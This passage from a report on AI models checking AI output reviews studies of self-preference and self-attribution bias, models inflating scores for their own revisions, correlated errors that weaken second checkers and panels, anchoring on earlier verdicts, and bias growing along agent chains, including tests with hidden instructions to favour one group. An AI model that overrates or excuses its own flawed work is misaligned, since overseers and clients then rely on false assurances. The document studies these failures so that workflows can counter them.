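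A plausible reason is that a label adds one fact to the prompt, while the patch's position in the conversation changes what the model is continuing. By the time a follow-up question asks for a rating, the model has already proposed the patch as a solution, and a favourable rating is consistent with that. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to behave as coherent agents may distort their judgement in this way, but they do not establish the internal mechanism.

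*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling identical material as the judge's own or as another's shifted the judge's scores. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts labelled as Claude's. The label changed the ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but by more in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Leaving the author's name out of the checker's prompt takes no effort, so it is a sensible precaution even if position matters more.

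Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The extra reasoning continues the same conversation, so it may build on the same cue. The blind spot, by contrast, nearly disappears in reasoning models. A firm that switches to a reasoning model may therefore get more spontaneous corrections but still get lenient verdicts.

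The tests used short, simple tasks, and most of the strongest evidence concerns code. Models also rated essays as less harmful when the conversation attributed them to the model, but the bias in open-ended question answering was modest and inconsistent. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 may not carry over unchanged to audit files or legal memos.

### Self-preference bias and the familiarity explanation

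Self-preference bias matters when a workflow compares texts, for example when it picks the best of several drafts or ranks job applications that different AI tools helped write. It's harder to measure than self-attribution bias because the texts differ, so a model that prefers its own draft may be choosing the better one.

One proposed cause is familiarity, which researchers measure as perplexity. This is calculated from the probability that the model assigns to the whole text:

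perplexity = P(w₁, …, wₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 5 means that, on average, a model was as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, because it picked tokens to which it assigned high probability. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models favoured low-perplexity text more than human judges did, whether or not the models had written it. On this account, a model overrates any text that resembles what it would have written, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

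The style of the text seems to affect how much a model favors its own answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models' preferences with the combined verdict of other strong models. The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training chose its own answers 18.7 percentage points more often than that verdict justified. After another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same style, the excess fell to 7.2 points.

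Familiarity is probably not the only cause. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that some self-preference remained among the texts with the lowest perplexity, clearly for programming tasks and barely for health questions. The bias was also stronger for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. Recognition may add to the bias, or whatever makes a text recognisable may also make it appealing. In either case, a firm may need to do more than remove the author's name to prevent it.

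### How refinement rounds amplify the bias

A biased judge can do more damage when its scores guide repeated revision. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate, write texts that included required words, and solve mathematics problems. Each model wrote feedback on its output, revised it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score. Xu and colleagues then compared the models' scores with human or automated measures of quality.

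A human rater scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each model before revision and 50 after ten rounds of revision. The scale runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation.

| Model | Points by which it overrated its first translations | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores did not measurably improve, although the translations became more fluent by automated measures. One sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4's translation described rats that had developed the disease. Two revisions changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then to "Presently" but left both errors in place. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score after the second revision was still −11. In professional work, the equivalent would be a memo that reads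 better after each round but still gives the client the wrong deadline.

Selection explains much of this overrating. A new version can score higher because it is better or because the model overrates it more, and keeping the higher-scoring version accepts both kinds. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when models chose among several candidate translations. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points with one candidate and by 20.9 points with 32. Any unreliable score would produce some of this inflation, even if the judge had no bias toward its own writing.

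Another experiment suggests that a model's own style contributes to the problem. Xu and colleagues asked three models to paraphrase translations by a separate system. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the original translations, but all three models rated their own paraphrases more generously, even though the paraphrases were worse.

The models in this study are now old, and larger ones did better. Llama 2 70B's overrating levelled off after about five rounds, but the two smaller versions' overrating kept growing. Translations also improved over successive rounds when the models received accurate feedback from an outside scoring tool, which had access to a correct translation and identified where the errors were and how serious they were. The tool did not supply the corrections, so the models could fix errors that their own feedback had missed. Firms rarely have a correct answer to compare with,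 but they can at least refuse to accept a model's score for its own revisions as proof of progress.

### How much self-preference is real?

A model that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) used a control to separate these possibilities. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, replaced it with a similarly inferior answer from another model, and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, its preference did not depend on having written the answer itself.

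Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. The control also reversed some earlier rankings. Chen and colleagues had found far more self-preference on general instructions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) than in the 14-billion-parameter version. In the reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, the smallest model chose inferior answers about half the time, whether they were its own or other models', which is close to guessing. The 14-billion-parameter version chose its own inferior answers about 9 percentage points more often than other models'.

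Some bias remained after the control. On multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers. That result is based on 58 questions, and most of the models are at least a generation old. The control is also imperfect because two inferior answers may not be equally bad.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as about equally good. They measured bias as the rate at which a judge consistently chose its own answer minus the rate at which it consistently chose a given outside answer. Eight models favoured their own text, nine disfavoured it and three were close to neutral. The difference was +31 percentage points for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −23 for Claude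 Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models were not reliably less biased. Asking judges to choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the models that had shown a marked bias.

These results make it hard to defend a general claim that models prefer their own work, but they don't make self-checking safe. If a checker accepts a wrong contract term because it can't recognise the error, the client suffers as much as if the checker had favoured its own answer. The remedy depends on the cause, because hiding who wrote the work doesn't help a checker that lacks the knowledge to find the error.

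### When the task is verifiable

Self-preference also seems to weaken when a model judges whether a specific correction meets a clear requirement. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-tier models write texts under rules such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program found drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking another rule. The model that wrote the draft then decided, in the same conversation, whether to accept the edit. A different model also decided whether to accept it, but in a new conversation.

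Over 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the experiment found no sign that authors defend their drafts, but it can't rule out a modest effect. The comparison models rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits depending on whose drafts they judged, and this wide variation could hide an effect of authorship.

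This result is compatible with the blind spot because Guey and Bougault gave the authoring model a ready-made correction, while Tsui's models had to notice the error unprompted. A model may readily fix its work once someone points out the problem. A firm can probably trust the model that wrote a draft to apply a verified correction, but this result doesn't show that the model can find what needs correcting.

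### What a fresh conversation removes

Having the work in the model's own turn triggers the blind spot and most of the self-attribution bias, and a fresh conversation takes it out of that turn. In the test of GPT-5's patches, a fresh conversation was the arrangement that reached an AUROC of 0.99. It also frees space in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic warns in its *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding tool, that performance degrades as this window fills up.

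The gain may be much smaller when the checker has to search a whole document for errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The same model then reviewed them in four ways. The F1 score in the table combines the share of planted errors that the reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error.

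| Review | Planted errors found | Findings that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh conversation, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second review in the same conversation, but its 1.5-point lead over a single review in the same conversation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). All four arrangements missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

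The evidence is weak in both directions. Song excluded one run of the same-conversation review because its records could not be verified. With that run included, the fresh review's lead would have been statistically significant. The remaining records contain no raw model output. Song notes in a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that the comparison also changed two things at once, because the fresh reviewer did not see the original request. Self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own mistakes, but the errors in this study were planted, so it may understate how much a fresh conversation helps a model catch real errors.

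Self-review is riskiest when a model rates open-ended work it has just produced in the same conversation, and its score decides whether the work goes out or gets another revision. Starting a fresh conversation takes little effort and removes the cues that come from where the work appears, so firms should treat it as the minimum for any check by the same model.

Starting a new conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so its gaps in knowledge and any preference for familiar wording can remain. A model that misreads the payment term "net 30 EOM" will probably misread it again. A different model might catch the mistake if it doesn't share the misreading.

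## What a second model or a panel of models adds

A second checker helps only when it flags errors that the first one passes. The benefit depends on how many errors each checker misses and on whether they miss the same ones.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong outputs, and the gate releases an output only if both pass it. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. Correlated errors, which two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce, raise this figure. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then

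P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With miss rates of 20%, the second term is 0.16ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 adds 6.4 percentage points and both checkers miss 10.4% of the errors. For the 50 wrong payment terms in the contract example, that means:

| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Wrong terms released, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 3.6 |
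| 0.4 | 10.4% | 5.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

One checker alone would let 10 errors through. At a correlation of 0.4, the second checker catches only about half of those 10, even though it catches 80% of errors overall.

Adding a checker to this gate can't let more errors through, but it can add false alarms. If each of two checkers flags 2% of the 950 correct terms, between 19 and 38 correct terms go to review, depending on how much their flags overlap.

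Improving the models' accuracy can reduce joint misses more than making them more independent. Reducing the correlation from 0.4 to 0.3 would cut joint misses from 10.4% to 8.8%. If the correlation stayed at 0.4, reducing both models' miss rates from 20% to 15% would cut joint misses to about 7.4%.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a study of shared errors has to correct for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) does this by considering only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

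On the first, Helm, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the second, run by Hugging Face, the average pair did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. This matters for an audit because a checker that is also wrong will still flag the producer's answer if its own is different.

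Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for accuracy in another way. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

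A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than their accuracy implies. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and it uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its final choice.

Both studies found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues estimated that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5.5 points. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing only models from different developers.

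The reason is still unclear. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and their preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to avoid it. Overlapping training data is a plausible but unproven cause in both studies. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute, because two models that both give the true answer would then count as making the same error.

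Similarity also affects how a model judges others. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the analysis controlled for the marked models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama 3.1 70B was more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B, scoring 51% to its 41%.

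### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of models is supposed to cancel out individual mistakes by majority vote. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven developers. On two of the datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which resembles checking whether a source supports a statement. On a third, they chose which of two explanations better fits a story. For these three datasets, the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

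Kohli measured the panel in effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information. For k judges whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As more judges of the same kind are added, this number approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so the panel would never reach three.

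| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (better of two answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin that could be due to chance. But a firm can't know which judge is best unless it has tested them on items with known answers. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy hardly helped, and the best of the stable voting methods closed only 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges.

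Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. The nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement was more informative, as the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the other 681 items. Releasing only unanimous verdicts would have held back about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have sent 68% of the items to a person.

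Some of these "errors" are disputable because people disagreed about the items too. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Assuming that annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets with human labels.

A panel with few effective votes can still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling e-commerce data, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The panel amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge.

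Average correlations can also hide how often every model fails at once. A workflow that chooses among several models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often this happened among 67 models. On open-ended mathematics and programming questions, all 67 sometimes failed together, and estimates based on pairwise correlations understated the rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right. Since most professional work is open-ended, multiple-choice tests may make a panel look more promising than it is.

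### Do checkers that work differently fail differently?

An alternative is to read a model's internal state instead of its answer. As a model processes a claim, it computes numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to use those numbers to tell true claims from false ones. A probe can pick up information missing from the model's answer, so its errors might differ from those in the answers.

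In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accepted the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models and five datasets. They compared the models' answers with probes, after adjusting both to accept equal shares of claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers, but 9.1% when judged by one type of probe.

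By the formula for two checkers, most of the improvement came from the product of the two error rates, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The labelled examples made each probe more accurate, but nothing in the training encouraged two probes to make different mistakes. The correlation between the probes' errors was 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers, and on average a second probe disagreed with only about 40% of the better probe's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors are concentrated on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions.

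The same study describes a partial way to detect shared errors without an answer key. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "the 30 days start at the invoice date" and "the 30 days do not start at the invoice date". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and contradictions revealed only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

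Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two kinds of more recent models in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, while an LLM judge reasons before it answers. They tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments that people had also made.

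They then looked at the 84 errors each decision model was most confident about. The LLM judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors. Human raters had disagreed about most of the items behind Jev's confident errors, so some of those errors may be matters of opinion. Shared training may partly explain the Decider's result, since its developer used another GPT-5.6 model to label some of its training data.

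A gate that sends only uncertain verdicts to a second model never sends it the confident errors, and given these results, the second model would probably approve many of them anyway. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated such gates with the three cheaper LLM judges as the second stage, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. But in the main tests, a gate that matched the best LLM judge cost less than half as much on most datasets.

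### What a different model does catch

The case for using a different model is stronger when it checks another model's work than when it joins a panel. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open-weight models as producers and checkers on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured a checker's benefit as the share of accepted answers that were correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before the check. By this measure, the checker in the first contract example produced a gain of 2.9 percentage points, because it passed 931 correct terms and 20 wrong ones, raising the share of correct terms from 95% to 97.9%.

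Checking generally helped most when the producer and the checker came from different model families, and least when a model checked itself. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Stronger models were worse at filtering their own answers but better at filtering those of other families. One likely reason self-checking helped them less is that they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1–2% of those from the older Qwen2.5.

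Song's experiment with 150 planted errors directly measures what a second review by a different model adds. Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh conversations together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Of the 85 errors that the mixed pair found, both reviewers found 35, Claude alone found 21 and GPT-5.4 alone found 29. Both missed the other 65. Independent reviewers with the same detection rates would both have missed about 54, and the formula for two checkers implies a correlation of about 0.31.

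It isn't clear how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better reviewer. On the files where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main result also came from one of the better pairs of runs. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%.

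The type of work also seemed to matter. On tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside model scored higher than all four in which Claude reviewed its own work. On code, a fresh Claude review scored higher than any outside model. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance, but they suggest that a firm should compare checkers separately for each type of work.

An outside model can also raise false alarms. Song used keywords to sort the outside models' 1,995 false alarms and attributed 187 of them to the models' training. In 136 of these, the model flagged a real tool or feature as nonexistent. In an accounting firm, an outside model with older training data might flag a new reporting standard as invented.

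### How an earlier verdict influences the next one

Even two dissimilar checkers lose some of their independence if the second can see the first one's verdict, because judgments tend to move toward a value already seen. Psychologists call this anchoring. It can easily happen in a workflow that stores each score with the document and passes both to the next step.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points,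 while GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Code reviews were the least affected.

A second test showed that a checker anchored by an earlier label can leave old errors in place and create new ones. It used 441 messages that people had classified under a company's compliance rules. An earlier model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these (21.6%) when it didn't see the earlier label, but only 25 (11.3%) when the prompt included it. The earlier model had classified the other 219 messages correctly, and GPT-4.1 got 167 of them right without seeing a label. When the researchers inserted a wrong label, GPT-4.1 switched to it in 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

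Telling the model to ignore earlier scores had mixed results. On the compliance messages, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy caused by wrong labels. In a separate test on one summary, it did not reduce the fall in GPT-4.1's score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the fall larger. The experiments don't separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, but a firm can leave both out of the second checker's prompt. It can keep the first verdict in its records and have the gate compare the two verdicts after the second checker finishes.

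### Which differences between checkers matter

Choosing a checker from a different developer is a reasonable default, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different developers and about 0.44 between judges from the same one. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a wider gap, with 0.34 across model families and 0.53 within them.

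Lower correlation does not always mean fewer shared errors. With one type of probe, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a firm should test the pair it plans to use.

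The second checker also has to catch enough errors on its own. Suppose a firm has two checkers that each miss 20% of errors, and it replaces one with a cheaper checker that misses 40%. Even if the correlation between their misses falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the pair would miss 11.9% of errors instead of 10.4%. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation.

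Rewording the instructions changes little. Kohli tried a reframed prompt and a different order of labels, and the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the number to 1.94. Giving each checker a different question may do more, for example asking one whether the payment term matches the clause and the other whether a later amendment changes it. As with self-correction, the benefit also depends on the type of problem, and Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematical and logical problems than on factual ones.

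Checkers can also be given different evidence. Song found that hiding the original request slightly improved the scores of the two weaker outside reviewers but not those of GPT-5.4, though this pattern is too uncertain to rely on. Giving the second checker additional documents is more promising in principle. For example, two models, however different, will both miss a change made in a separate amendment if they see only the original contract.

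An external second check, such as the comparison with invoice due dates, can differ most from the first in its method. It should not repeat a model's misreading of the clause, but it would still miss the error if someone had set up the billing system with the same wrong term.

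## How unequal treatment of groups survives checking and can grow

Adding a checker usually lowers a firm's total error rate, but it may help some groups of clients less than others. Even a check that removes most errors can leave one group with most of the remaining ones.

### A lower error rate with a worse ratio

Suppose a firm processes 800 files from group A and 200 from group B. The producer gets 5% of A's files wrong and 10% of B's. The checker catches 80% of the errors in A's files but only 40% of those in B's, and the reviser fixes every error the checker catches and introduces no new ones.

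| | Group A (800 files) | Group B (200 files) | All 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 60 (6%) |
| Caught and fixed | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Wrong after the check | 8 (1%) | 12 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

Both groups have lower error rates than before, and the gap between them is still five percentage points. But B's clients used to be twice as likely as A's to get a wrong result, and now they are six times as likely. They make up a fifth of the clients, and their share of the errors has risen from a third to 60%.

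If e is a group's initial error rate and d is the share of its errors that the workflow catches and fixes, the group's residual error rate is e(1 − d). The ratio between the groups is then

ratio after the check = (e_B / e_A) × (1 − d_B) / (1 − d_A)

The second factor is the share of B's errors that the checker misses divided by the share of A's. Here that is 60% divided by 20%, which triples the original ratio of two. The ratio grows whenever the checker misses a larger share of B's errors than of A's. The change in the percentage-point gap depends on e × d, the amount the check takes off each group's error rate. In the example this is four points for both groups, so the gap stays the same. If the checker caught only 20% of B's errors, the gap would widen to seven points. If it caught 80% of the errors in both groups, the gap would shrink to one point and the ratio would stay at two.

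A firm could also compare A's and B's shares of correct results. B's share was 94.7% of A's before the check and 94.9% after it, so this ratio barely changed. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) used a similar ratio for favourable scores, with a threshold of four-fifths. All the LLMs it tested fell below 80% when it combined race and gender, while a purpose-built scoring model stayed at about 91% or higher. The firm in the example would easily pass a four-fifths test on correct results, even though B's clients get six times as many errors per file. When errors are rare, a firm needs to compare the error rates themselves.

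A checker that reviews one file at a time can't detect the inequality, because it exists only in the pattern across 1,000 verdicts. A gate that requires a total residual error rate below 2.5% would release the whole batch.

An AI tool can treat groups unequally even when no individual decision is wrong. Suppose it requests an extra document in borderline cases, and does so more often for one group than another. Each request may be defensible, so even a perfect checker that reviews one file at a time would approve it. To find the pattern, someone has to compare the request rates between groups, with enough files in each group for the rates to be stable, or resubmit the same file under a different name.

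### Why a checker may miss more errors in one group

The detection rates of 80% and 40% are invented, and published tests rarely report such rates by group. But a difference is plausible, because whatever makes B's files hard for a model to process may also make them hard for a model to check.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences that mention two workers by occupation and asked which worker a pronoun referred to. On sentences with only one possible reading, Falcon 40B chose the right worker for 95.7% of the male pronouns and 89.9% of the female ones. A checker built on this model would be less reliable on files about women. The difference was only 0.2 percentage points with Llama 3 70B, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the model.

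The checker may also receive less information about one group. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) had models summarise résumés after changing cues to the applicant's gender or race. Gender made almost no measurable difference to the summaries. Race made some difference for every model but one, and for Mixtral 8x7B the summaries differed significantly in about 17% of the statistical tests. These effects are modest, but a checker that reads only the summary can't restore a detail the summary omits.

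### What happens in a chain of agents

Many workflows pass a file through several agents, each reading what the earlier ones wrote. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested whether bias grows along such a chain. They adapted 70 scenarios from a discrimination test by Anthropic. Each scenario describes three people who differ in age, gender and race but are in nearly the same situation, such as patients who need the same kidney. An agent gives a probability for choosing each person, with the three adding up to 1, and explains its answer. In the basic design, four identical agents answer in turn, and each reads the reasoning of all those before it.

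Li and colleagues measured how unequal the probabilities were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For k options with probabilities sorted from smallest (p₁) to largest (pₖ),

G = [(2×1 − k − 1)p₁ + (2×2 − k − 1)p₂ + … + (2k − k − 1)pₖ] / k

With three options, this is two-thirds of the difference between the highest and the lowest probability. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.267, while 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.4. (The paper's formal definition divides by k − 1 and its worked examples divide by k, but the choice doesn't affect the ratios between agents.)

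| Model | Gini, first agent | Gini, fourth agent | Fourth divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

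For GPT-4o-mini, the average difference between the most and least favoured person grew from about 15 to 24 percentage points. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers became more even.

Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the first agent leaning slightly toward one person, more or less by chance, and writing a reason that later agents treat as evidence. This resembles anchoring on an earlier score, except that the earlier verdict now comes with an argument. In a further test with the two DeepSeek models, the increase was smaller when each agent saw only the previous agent's opinion, which fits this explanation.

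A single added sentence can be enough to start the process. A Gemini model gave three visa applicants probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Li and colleagues then added a sentence saying that young people often accomplish innovative achievements. With that sentence included, the first agent gave the youngest applicant 0.6 and the oldest 0.1. The second agent raised the youngest applicant's probability to 0.7, where it stayed. In a firm, such a sentence could come from any background document the workflow retrieves.

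Giving the agents different jobs helped only briefly. In one version, a Judger made an initial assessment, an Analyst examined it, a Reflector evaluated the earlier reasoning and a Summarizer wrote the final answer. The Reflector, which acts much like a checker, produced a lower Gini than the Analyst with six of the eight models. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell from 0.147 to 0.091, which was also below the Judger's 0.116. But the Summarizer raised the Gini with all eight models, to 0.148 with DeepSeek-V3, and every chain ended with a higher Gini than it started with. In a workflow with this pattern, the final write-up would undo some of the improvement from the check, so a firm should test the version it sends out.

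Mixing two models didn't prevent the increase either. In a more densely connected system run over four rounds, the Gini coefficient reached 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with both models.

### Is a more polarised answer a more biased one?

The Gini coefficient measures how lopsided an answer is, but not who benefits. If the chain strongly favours a woman in one scenario and a man in the next, the Gini is high in both, although neither gender is worse off overall. Li and colleagues did check who benefits in a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, and found that its final choices favoured younger people, women and Black people. However, that result covers only the end of the chain, so it doesn't establish that the preference grew along the way.

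Some of the lopsidedness may also be reasonable, because an even split isn't obviously right in every scenario. In the kidney scenario, the patients are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents preferred the youngest because he was likely to benefit for longest. People disagree about whether age should count, but a doctor could give the same reason. In a hiring scenario, one candidate has 100 years of experience, which the agents treated as a probable mistake, and another is the only one to have launched a diversity initiative.

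The prompts are a bigger problem. They included a question about who should be prioritised and an instruction to consider age, race and gender, which a sensible firm would tell its tools to ignore. The agents sometimes gave nearly equal probabilities anyway, but the instruction makes it hard to know how much of the effect would appear in ordinary work. The eight models in the main tests are also old now.

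The study does establish that agents can become more confident without any new information. In an audit, a weak suspicion about a file could therefore turn into a firm finding after three more agents have read it, even if no group is involved.

### When a pipeline reduces bias

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, used newer models and a measure that shows who benefits. The models predicted whether students would fail a course. In some runs, a hidden instruction told one or more agents to favour female students, or male students, in borderline cases. Favor Bias Strength (FBS) is the change this causes in the predicted failure rates:

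FBS = (b_f − r_f) + (r_o − b_o)

Here b is a group's predicted failure rate without the hidden instruction, r is the rate with it, and f and o stand for the favoured group and the other group. If the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 20% and the other group's rises from 30% to 35%, FBS is 0.15.

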